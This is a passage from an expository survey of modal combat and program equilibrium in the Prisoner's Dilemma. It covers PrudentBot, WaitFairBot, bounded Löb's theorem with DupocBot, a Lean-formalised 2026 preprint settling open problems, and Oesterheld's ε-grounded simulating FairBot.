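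The poster's diagnosis was that the □□p agent is unexploitable, but PA+1 cannot prove this because it cannot even prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. This is correct, but PA+1 cannot prove that FairBot is unexploitable either. For example, the opponent with the formula □⊥ cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 on, while FairBot still cooperates with it at level 1. Ruling out this exploitation takes PA+2. The opponent with the formula □□⊥ cooperates for one more level, so ruling out its exploitation of FairBot takes PA+3. Each additional □ raises the requirement by one level, so no PA+n can prove that FairBot is safe from every opponent. PA+1 can prove only that DefectBot does not exploit FairBot, which is all that PrudentBot's test requires.

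### PrudentBot with a much stronger second test

The gap between PrudentBot's two systems can be much wider than this, and Barasz and colleagues note that widening it does not make PrudentBot less safe. An opponent passes the test if it defects against DefectBot at every level from n on. The table gives the smallest n that works for each of several opponents.

| Opponent | Levels at which it cooperates with DefectBot | Smallest n |
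|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 0 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 1 |
| □□p agent | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| FairBot with PA+1 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| FairBot with PA+5 | 0 to 5 | 6 |
| Agent with ten boxes before p | 0 to 9 | 10 |

For a FairBot, this means that PA+n must prove the consistency of the system the FairBot uses. When two PrudentBots use different systems, the system each uses for its DefectBot test must likewise prove the consistency of the system the other uses for its cooperation test. The original PrudentBot, with PA and PA+1, therefore defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+100 cooperates with both of them, and also with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

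PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot when n is large, because CooperateBot fails the test in any sound system. A larger n only delays this defection from level 2 to level n + 1, so other programs need a stronger system to predict it. When agents can search proofs of any length, it is hard to see another disadvantage to a large n.

Still, for every choice of n, PrudentBot defects against some peers. With PA+100 in its second test, for example, it defects against a FairBot that uses PA+100. Its programmer could switch that test to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove the consistency of every PA+n. The agent would then cooperate with all the FairBots and all the agents with extra boxes. But no formula of GL expresses provability in ZFC, so the result would not be a modal agent, and the level method would not apply to its matches.

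### WaitFairBot

Barasz and colleagues describe a family of opponents that no single modal agent can handle unless it also cooperates with DefectBot. For each number k, WaitFairBotₖ cooperates if PA+k is consistent and PA+k proves that the opponent cooperates. With □ᵏ for k boxes in a row, its formula is:

¬□ᵏ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᵏ⊥ → p)

WaitFairBotₖ is a FairBot for PA+k with a consistency check in front. If PA is sound, the check always succeeds, but PA+k cannot prove that it does. WaitFairBotₖ defects against everyone from level 0 to level k. After that, it cooperates as long as the opponent has cooperated at every level from k on.

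In the simplest case, k = 0, the formula reduces to ¬□⊥ ∧ □p. This agent defects against a copy of itself, as we saw. The table shows its matches against FairBot and against a FairBot that uses PA+1.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot₀ against FairBot | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot with PA+1 | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot₀ against FairBot with PA+1 | D | C | C | C |

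FairBot defects at level 1 because WaitFairBot₀ defected at level 0. WaitFairBot₀ cooperates at level 1, but its earlier defection still makes FairBot defect, so both defect from level 2 on. The FairBot that uses PA+1 ignores level 0, so both cooperate and get 2.

This FairBot fails against WaitFairBot₁, which also defects at level 1. A FairBot with PA+2 succeeds against WaitFairBot₁ but fails against WaitFairBot₂. Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBotₖ for all sufficiently large k. They only sketch a proof in a footnote, because the full version had "ballooned" the section, but the level method gives a short proof.

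Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and suppose it does so at every level from m on. Choose any k that is at least m. Up to level k, WaitFairBotₖ defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. X's action at each level depends only on what its opponent does at lower levels, so up to level k X acts as it would against DefectBot, and it therefore defects at level k. WaitFairBotₖ cooperates only with opponents that cooperate from level k on, so it never cooperates with X.

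The footnote is meant to show the stronger conclusion that X also defects, but this is not true of every X. Suppose X cooperates unless PA proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot. Then X defects against DefectBot, as the claim requires. WaitFairBotₖ cooperates with CooperateBot, so PA cannot prove that it defects against CooperateBot, and X cooperates with WaitFairBotₖ. But PA+k cannot prove that X cooperates, so WaitFairBotₖ defects and X gets 0. The claim about mutual cooperation still holds.

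Therefore, no modal agent does as well as possible against all of these opponents. The best score against DefectBot is 1, which an agent gets only by defecting. The best score against WaitFairBotₖ is 2, because WaitFairBotₖ cannot be exploited. CooperateBot gets that score for every k, but it gets 0 from DefectBot. Any agent that gets 1 from DefectBot gets at most 1 from WaitFairBotₖ for large enough k.

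### Opponents that punish

There is a simpler reason why no program is best against every opponent. Given any program X, let Y be the program that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against Y, while any other program gets 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use this example to rule out the most obvious definition of an optimal agent. More generally, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code, however irrelevant.

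Y is not a modal agent, because it compares source code, but allowing only modal opponents would not avoid the problem, according to Barasz and colleagues. They state that any two modal agents either act identically against all modal agents, or face some modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

Suppose X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against W. Some PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. Let Z be the modal agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z then cooperates with X. It defects against Y, because PA+n is sound and so does not prove that Y cooperates with W. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, let Z look for a proof that its opponent defects against W. So whichever action an agent takes against W, some modal opponent defects against it because of that action.

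Barasz and colleagues' example is TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. How the opponent treats TrollBot itself makes no difference. One can just as easily write a reversed TrollBot, which cooperates if PA+1 proves that the opponent *defects* against DefectBot. The table gives the payoffs of four agents.

| Agent | Against DefectBot | Against TrollBot | Against the reversed TrollBot |
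|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 | 3 |

To get more than 1 against TrollBot, an agent has to cooperate with DefectBot, and it then gets 0 against DefectBot instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. So no program gets the highest available score against both of these modal opponents, and therefore none gets it against every modal opponent.

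### JustBot and the choice of opponents

Another difficulty is deciding which opponents to include when judging an agent. JustBot and FairBot each cooperate with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. They are therefore behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they treat every opponent alike, and differ only in their text. A commenter under *Is there only one FairBot?* wrote both in a Lisp-like notation. FairBot checks what the opponent does when given FairBot's own code, and JustBot runs the same check with a pasted copy of FairBot's code.

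No modal agent can exploit JustBot. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A modal agent acts the same way towards behaviourally equivalent opponents, so X also cooperates with JustBot.

A program that checks its opponent's exact text can easily exploit JustBot. Suppose X cooperates with the exact source code of FairBot and defects against everything else. JustBot cooperates with X because PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. But X defects against JustBot, whose source code is different, so JustBot gets 0. FairBot gets 2 against X.

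JustBot and FairBot get the same results against modal opponents, so a standard that tests agents only against those opponents and accepts FairBot must also accept JustBot, which any text-reading program can exploit. But a standard that allows text-reading opponents also allows the program that cooperates with everyone except X.

### Earlier results on machines that play games

Barasz and colleagues compare these obstacles with two older results in game theory. Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990) studies games between Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input. Anderlini proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even when all the machines are economic optimisers. He relates this result to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational.

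A simple game shows how such a result can arise. Row wins if the two players make the same choice, and Column wins if they make different choices. Column submits a program that runs Row's program on the text of Column's program and then makes the opposite choice. Row's program therefore either gives an answer that loses or never gives one, in which case Row has not played.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always the best reply. In modal combat, players submit programs instead of moves, and no agent is best against all opponents, even though a short calculation settles every match between modal agents.

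Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by restricting the players. Both players use algorithms, and each knows the other's. Rational play is possible when the games belong to a natural class of solvable games and the opponents' algorithms are themselves rational, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. It is also possible for many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

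The computational problem returns when the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated and players value later payoffs less. According to *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), in this game and many others like it, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

### Would anyone write such opponents?

Barasz and colleagues respond to the obstacles much as Canning does, by narrowing the range of opponents. They expect to meet agents that ignore predictions, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that use predictions sensibly, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. Among these, they consider PrudentBot "good enough". They do not expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, though they would like an elegant way to make this argument precise.

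The argument is convincing for TrollBot, since it is hard to think of a reason to reward cooperation with DefectBot. But TrollBot can't be unnatural because of its complexity, since its formula is one letter inside one box, which is shorter than PrudentBot's. If we averaged an agent's scores over all opponents and gave shorter programs more weight, TrollBot would count for more than PrudentBot. The reversed TrollBot would offset some of TrollBot's influence, by an amount that depends on the language used to measure program length.

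Punishing an agent for how it treats a third party is not strange in itself either. The reversed TrollBot's only rule is PrudentBot's second test. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so one could fairly say that PrudentBot punishes CooperateBot too.

In a contest, entrants may also have reasons to write opponents that would never arise otherwise. Someone who can submit several programs could write one entry, X, and a group of helpers that cooperate with X and defect against everyone else. With enough helpers, X gets a higher total score than PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues assume in their argument that the other programmers are each trying to do well with a single program.

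WaitFairBot is the hardest of these opponents to dismiss as unlikely, because a careful programmer might well make an agent check that its proof system is consistent before relying on it. One commenter added such a check to Slepnev's program so that the agent would act correctly even if PA turned out to be inconsistent. That agent lost FairBot's cooperation because it defects at level 0, as WaitFairBot₀ does. WaitFairBotₖ with a large k is less likely, because its programmer would have to choose a very strong system and then check that system too. A PrudentBot that uses a very strong system in its second test can handle the stronger FairBots that people might plausibly submit, but it still fails against WaitFairBot₀ because its cooperation test uses PA.

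### Optimality for an agent without an opponent

Later forum posts discussed an easier problem, in which an agent faces an environment instead of another player. They covered a modal version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses by working out what would follow if its own program returned each possible action. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that it can prove would lead to that outcome. If it finds one, it takes it. Otherwise it tries the second-best outcome, and so on.

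*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* starts from an earlier theorem that, for every decision problem of a certain kind, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it searches for proofs in PA+φ. Because φ can simply state which action leads to which outcome, the post proves a more informative version. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory if its proof system can prove which action the rival would take on the problem and what outcome it would get.

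The theorem assumes that the problem is *provably extensional*, meaning GL proves that the outcome depends only on the action, not on how the agent chose it. Suppose the rival takes action a and gets outcome o. Modal UDT's system proves this, and since only the action matters, it also proves that modal UDT would get o by taking a. So the search either reaches this pair and stops, or has already stopped at an outcome at least as good. Because the system is sound, modal UDT gets the outcome it has a proof of. A comment on the post adds that the problems don't each need a special axiom, because PA+n is strong enough if n is large.

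However, the right n depends on the problem, and no version of modal UDT is best on every problem of this kind. For any modal decision theory T, we can write a problem that pays 5 for the action T takes on that problem and 10 for any other action. T gets 5, and the problem is extensional because the payoff depends only on the action. A version of modal UDT with a stronger system can work out what T does and get 10, but we can then write the same type of problem against that version.

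Modal combat does not meet the theorem's assumption, because FairBot's action depends on whether PA *proves* that its opponent cooperates. Two opponents that both cooperate can therefore get different results from it. An odd agent with the formula □¬p cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects. The best available score against FairBot is 2, which CooperateBot gets, and the best against the odd agent is 3, which DefectBot gets. No modal agent can get both, because at level 0 a modal agent takes the same action against everyone. If the agent cooperates at level 0, PA cannot prove that it defects against the odd agent, so the odd agent defects. If the agent defects at level 0, PA cannot prove that it cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects.

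*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests whether stronger proof systems would solve the problem of environments that predict the agent. It considers "escalating" modal UDT, which moves to a stronger system each time a search fails, so that later searches can use the fact that earlier ones found nothing. The environment predicts the agent using PA+n, with n larger than the number of searches the agent makes. Even so, the post gives one environment in which PA+n fails to predict the agent, and another in which an agent that always takes one fixed action gets a better outcome than escalating modal UDT.

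## Do the results hold when agents have limited time to search for proofs?

FairBot cannot run on a real computer. Against DefectBot, for example, there is no proof of cooperation to find, so without an oracle FairBot would search forever and never choose a move.

A program that has to finish needs a proof budget k, the maximum length of the proofs it searches. DupocBot(k) is FairBot with a budget of k characters. Its search always ends because only finitely many texts are that short.

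If the budget is too small, an agent misses even obvious proofs. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot(10) against DefectBot. Ten characters are too few to write a proof that DefectBot defects, so CupodBot(10) cooperates and gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects. DupocBot is safer when its budget is too small because it defects against everyone, so it loses the chance to cooperate but no opponent can exploit it.

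A budget may also break the argument that two FairBots cooperate. Löb's theorem relies on going from a proof to a proof that the first one exists, and without a budget the extra length doesn't matter. But two copies of DupocBot(k) each need a proof of at most k characters that the other finds a proof of at most k characters. Checking a proof line by line usually takes more characters than the proof itself, so the proof about the proof seems never to fit within k characters.

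### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that the argument still works if the budget is large enough. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019). The theorem applies to any proof system S, such as a suitable version of PA, that meets three conditions:

- S can express every computable function.
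- S can write a number k in about lg k symbols, where lg k is the logarithm of k to base 2, roughly the number of binary digits in k. The usual notation of PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, with one S for each unit, so just naming the budget k would use up the whole budget.
- S allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long expression only once.

The theorem also depends on how many characters S needs to check a proof. Let E(n) be a number of characters that is always enough for S to prove that a given n-character proof exists. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem provers.

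Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable budget that grows faster than E(c · lg k) for every constant c. Suppose S proves that, for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and S proves this.

The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths. Take the case f(k) = k, which is the one DupocBot needs. Choose a small budget s and a medium budget m, both depending on k, so that for large k

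- s is much larger than lg k,
- m is much larger than E(s), and
- k is much larger than m.

If the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, s can be the cube root of k and m the square of s. For k = 10¹², s is 10,000 characters and m is 100 million, while k has only 40 binary digits. The notation □ₛφ means "φ has a proof of at most s characters", and □ₘ and □ₖ are defined similarly. S proves each line below for all sufficiently large k.

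| Line | Theorem of S | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)) | Diagonal lemma, in a version that allows a variable k |
| 2 | □ₛψ(k) → (□ₘ□ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k)) | Joining the proofs takes s + m characters plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than k |
| 3 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₘ□ₛψ(k) | Checking a proof of s characters takes at most E(s), which is less than m |
| 4 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k) | Lines 2 and 3 |
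| 5 | □ₖp(k) → p(k) | The assumption |
| 6 | □ₛψ(k) → p(k) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ψ(k) | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □ₛψ(k) | Explained below |
| 9 | p(k) | Lines 6 and 8 |

The limited budget could have broken the argument at line 8, which requires a proof of ψ(k) that fits into the small budget s. Lines 1 to 7 form a single proof that covers all large k, so its length doesn't depend on k. Proving ψ(k) for a particular k takes one more line, which substitutes that number and adds roughly lg k characters. As k grows, s eventually exceeds the total length.

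### Two copies of DupocBot

Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. S can prove this implication for all k from the source code, so the assumption in line 5 holds. By the theorem, two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate whenever k is above some threshold.

Critch uses the result to challenge causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Suppose two DupocBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. The dominance argument for defecting fails here, even though what one computer prints has no effect on the other. A player cannot gain by printing D instead of C, because DupocBot is unexploitable and no program can get 3 from it by defecting.

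DupocBot can now finish its search in principle, but it may take far too long. Critch and colleagues' Python version tries all texts in alphabetical order. With about 100 printable characters, there are about 10²⁰ texts of length ten.

The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, however. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A programmer can prepare such proofs only for opponents written in an expected way, so this speed limits the range of peers. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DupocBot could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer if it used the search methods of existing proof assistants, but they list this as an open problem.

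### Which bounded agents cooperate with each other?

DupocBot's cooperation doesn't require identical programs. Critch proves cooperation for a class of agents he calls *G-fair*, where G is a function that sets an extra allowance of proof length. An agent with budget k is G-fair if S proves that the agent cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. The extra allowance is needed because a proof about a long program, or about one whose own budget is a very large number, takes more characters to write.

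If G grows fast enough, then for any two kinds of G-fair agent there is a threshold, and the agents cooperate whenever both their budgets are above it, even if the budgets are unequal. When the effort of checking a proof is proportional to its length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough.

To prove this, Critch lets p(k) be the statement "the two agents cooperate whenever both their budgets exceed k". Substituting two particular agents' budgets into a short proof of p(k) gives a proof about those agents. The allowance guarantees that both agents search far enough to find this proof, so both cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then applies.

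DupocBot with this extra allowance is G-fair, whatever language it is written in. CooperateBot is also G-fair, because it always cooperates, so being G-fair doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe from exploitation. CliqueBot and PrudentBot are not G-fair. CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot, and PrudentBot requires more than a proof that its opponent cooperates.

Bounded agents also give programmers a reason to write clear code. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify within its budget that its opponent will cooperate. If an opponent always cooperates but its code is too convoluted to analyse within that budget, DupocBot defects and the opponent gets 0.

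### Agents with other rules

Two CupodBots with small budgets find no proof and cooperate, but with large budgets they defect on each other. A larger budget has the opposite effect on two DupocBots, moving them from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Critch and colleagues also consider agents that don't need certainty. Their probabilistic DupocBot searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the search budgets are large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these bounds are 80% and 81%. Critch and colleagues think, but haven't proved, that similar results might hold for reasoners that don't use formal logic, as long as they can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about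 the resources this takes.

CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent does too, and cooperates if it finds one. This is the rule obtained by translating Gauthier's constrained maximisation into provability logic, with a budget added. When two CIMCICs meet, a short proof that both cooperate would be easy to turn into a proof of the conditional, which makes both cooperate. For large budgets, CIMCIC therefore cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot. It is also unexploitable, because when it cooperates, the conditional it has proved is true, so the opponent cooperates too.

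Not every match follows this pattern. The bounded version of Löb's theorem applies when a short proof of some outcome would bring that outcome about. There is no such outcome when DupocBot plays CupodBot. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, each because its search fails. Critch and colleagues could not settle this match and listed it as the third of ten open problems in their paper.

### Settling a match by swapping C and D

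Swapping C and D in DupocBot's text gives CupodBot's text, but this symmetry doesn't prove that the two make opposite moves. Critch and colleagues point out that the swap doesn't carry over to the program that checks the proofs, so a proof about cooperation might fit into the budget while the corresponding proof about defection is slightly too long.

In a 2026 preprint, Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a suitable proof system S, which is PA with two extra symbols, c_C and c_D, for the two actions. An extra axiom, stated in both possible orders, specifies that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. They measure a proof's length by the number of symbols in it. Swapping c_C and c_D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a statement has a proof within budget k exactly when its swapped version does.

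One more detail needs care. Statements about programs have to name them, and a program's ordinary name is its code number, which does not contain c_C or c_D and so would not change in the swap. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that does change, when necessary, into the name of the swapped program. It follows that swapping C and D in both programs swaps the moves that they make. The match between DupocBot and CupodBot then takes four steps:

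1. Suppose DupocBot(k) plays a and CupodBot(k) plays b.
2. Swap C and D in both programs. DupocBot turns into CupodBot, which now plays the opposite of a, and CupodBot turns into DupocBot.
3. The same two programs are still playing each other, so CupodBot must still play b. Hence b is the opposite of a.
4. One of them therefore cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

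DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, as in the match between their unbounded versions. The result holds at every budget because the argument doesn't require estimating the length of a proof. It does require S to treat the two actions symmetrically. Otherwise the four steps fail, and one would have to compare proof lengths.

### A published example that was wrong

Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. They describe this as a way to pre-empt exploitation. They give DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answer that both cooperate, which seems obvious, since CooperateBot never defects.

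Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID in fact defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. If DIMCID defects, the conditional is true, because its "if" part, that DIMCID cooperates, is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give a slightly longer proof of the conditional, which would make DIMCID defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so DIMCID behaves like DefectBot, despite its more complicated code.

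The level method gives the same answer for an unbounded version. At level 0 every search succeeds, so DIMCID defects. At each later level, the conditional is true at all lower levels because DIMCID defected there, so it defects again.

This also settles the sixth open problem, which is to determine the outcome when DupocBot plays DIMCID. For large budgets, DIMCID defects, so DupocBot finds no proof of DIMCID's cooperation and also defects.

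### How far can one trust the machine-checked proofs?

Duclaux and colleagues have formalised their theory in Lean, including the system S, the lengths of proofs and the programs. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The authors designed the definitions and the statements of the results, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months.

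That doesn't necessarily make the proofs less reliable, because Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step, accepts only valid proofs, whoever or whatever wrote them. The development contains no unfinished proofs and adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what the authors intend. If proof length were defined wrongly, for example, Lean would correctly verify theorems about the wrong quantity. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions on which all their results rest. Anyone relying on the results has to read those ten and trust the underlying library of mathematical logic, which is much less work than checking 159,000 lines. The error about DIMCID, where specialists had published the wrong answer to an exercise they considered easy, shows why this is worth doing.

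About 96,000 of the lines are used to bound the work needed to check a proof inside S. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

This result would not help anyone choose a budget for a real program. The argument works only if E(lg k) is smaller than k. Even if every constant in the bound were 1, the sixteenth power of lg k would not stay below k until k was around 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, since the bound is only an upper estimate of the work needed for checking. Critch and colleagues had asked for a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and for a program that uses it to calculate the budget each match requires. Duclaux and colleagues prove that thresholds exist but do not calculate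 them.

Their main table covers twelve programs, which makes 78 pairs, counting each program's match against a copy of itself. The Lean proofs establish the outcome for 69 of these. For the other nine, the outcome depends on a question about the lengths of proofs, and the Lean proofs show only what would happen under each possible answer.

### The cost of proving that a search fails

All nine undecided matches involve a program that has to prove that another program's search finds nothing. In the unbounded theory, PA can never prove this about its own searches, because it would have to prove its own consistency. With a budget of k symbols, there are only finitely many texts to search, so S can always prove that a failed search fails, if necessary by checking them all, but that proof may itself have more than k symbols.

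Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that this does happen. AntiBot searches with budget k for a proof that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose the search succeeds. S is sound, so AntiBot defects. But AntiBot cooperates when its search succeeds, which is a contradiction. The search therefore fails.
2. Since the search fails, AntiBot defects, and the statement is true.
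3. Suppose S could prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects because its search fails. That would be exactly the proof AntiBot is looking for, so the search would succeed, contradicting step 1.

Any proof that AntiBot's search fails, and that AntiBot therefore defects, must be longer than k symbols. AntiBot's statement is a finite version of Gödel's sentence G. It is equivalent to "this statement has no proof of at most k symbols", and it is true. Unlike G, it can be proved in S, but the proof takes more than k symbols.

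AntiBot is an artificial case, and it doesn't show that every failed search is this hard to certify. CupodTrollBot is a simpler program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is an exact copy of CupodBot(k). Against DupocBot(k) it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot(k) will cooperate only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and nobody knows whether it can.

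Proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails is difficult because it almost amounts to proving that S has no proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols. A contradiction proves everything, so if S had a proof of one that short, S would also prove within k symbols that DupocBot is CupodBot, and the search would succeed.

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. This bound doesn't rule out a proof shorter than n symbols. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols, and they call this the bounded consistency problem. If DupocBot(k) found its proof about CupodTrollBot for all large k, the answer would be yes.

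The fifth open problem of Critch and colleagues, the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, also depends on proofs of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues prove that there are three cases for large k:

| What the searches find | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC proves that its cooperation implies CupodBot's | C | C |
| CIMCIC finds no proof, but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects | D | D |
| Neither finds a proof | C | D |

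Unless they say otherwise, Duclaux and colleagues assume that proofs of failure do not fit into the budget, including in their population models and their study of programs with a partial view of the opponent. This assumption matches the unbounded theory, where such proofs don't exist. They call it a convention rather than a theorem, and repeat the analysis under the opposite assumption.

Part of the difficulty comes from giving both programs the same budget. A program that only searches proofs of up to k symbols can't find one that takes 2k. But if CupodTrollBot keeps its budget of k and DupocBot gets a sufficiently larger one, DupocBot will find the proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and both will cooperate.

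### PrudentBot with a budget

PrudentBot has this problem with its most important opponents. To cooperate with DupocBot(k), PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot(k)'s proof search fails. Critch and colleagues list whether a bounded PrudentBot exists as their ninth open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues write a version of PrudentBot with limited proof search and work out the results of its matches. It runs both of PrudentBot's tests in S with the same budget k. For large k, the results are as follows, with PrudentBot's move first.

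| Opponent | If proofs of failure don't fit into k symbols | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| CupodBot | D, C | D, D |
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| Its own copy | D, D | C, C |

If the proofs don't fit, this agent exploits CooperateBot but defects against its peers, as the simplified, unbounded PrudentBot that used PA for both tests does. So the program exists, but whether it cooperates with its peers, as PrudentBot is meant to, depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs.

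The original PrudentBot avoided the corresponding problem by using PA+1 for its second test. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. That is true in their framework, where every program searches in S. But a program can also search for short proofs in a stronger system. Let S+1 be S with the added axiom that S is consistent, and suppose PrudentBot uses S for the cooperation test and S+1 for the DefectBot test, both with budget k. Against DupocBot(k), the argument would go as follows:

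1. S+1 has a single proof, covering every k, that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot. Substituting a particular k adds only about lg k symbols, so for large k the proof fits into the budget.
2. S can verify step 1. Within S, only the cooperation test then remains, and each agent cooperates if it finds a short proof that the other does.
3. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, both cooperate.

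The same reasoning should apply to two copies of this PrudentBot. CooperateBot would still fail the DefectBot test, because S+1 is sound. If the details hold up, the bounded consistency problem is an obstacle only to building a bounded PrudentBot within one system. Duclaux and colleagues' preprint does not analyse this two-system version, so this version lacks the machine-checked proof that their other matches have.

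## Can agents get the same result by simulation or by other tests?

Proof search works only on opponents that a formal system can analyse. A large neural network may cooperate reliably without anyone being able to prove it, but it is easy to run. Two programs that simulate each other would normally never finish. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) by making the program stop simulating at random.

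### A simulation that ends

The ε-grounded FairBot uses a small probability ε, such as 0.1, and has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on the ε-grounded FairBot's own source code, and make the same move.

When two copies play, the first stops at step 1 with probability ε and otherwise runs the second, which does the same, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It contains 1/ε programs on average, or 10 if ε is 0.1.

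The chain stops only when a program cooperates at step 1, so the last program in it always cooperates. The program before it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore always cooperate, even though each program cooperates unconditionally only 10% of the time. If the program defected at step 1 instead, both players would defect for the same reason.

Only one of the players has to be able to stop simulating the other. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), one player's ε can be 0. A program that always copies its simulated opponent therefore cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot.

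To see whether defecting pays, suppose an opponent cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot with probability p. The simulated opponent gets the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)p. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the other player cooperates, so the opponent's expected payoff is

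2c + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

A program that always defects (p = 0) earns 1 + 2ε, while one that always cooperates earns 2. If ε is at most ½, defecting therefore earns no more than cooperating, and two copies of the simulating program form a program equilibrium. Oesterheld uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which raise the limit to ⅔.

The ε-grounded FairBot gives a weaker guarantee than FairBot, because DefectBot exploits it with probability ε. An opponent that randomises can exploit it more often. If ε is 0.1 and the opponent cooperates with probability p = ½, the opponent defects while the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates in 27.5% of matches, and the ε-grounded FairBot defects while the opponent cooperates in 22.5%. The ε-grounded FairBot's expected payoff is 1 − ε + (1 + ε)p, so it never falls below 1 − ε.

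A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer.

| ε | Average length of a chain between two copies | Expected payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
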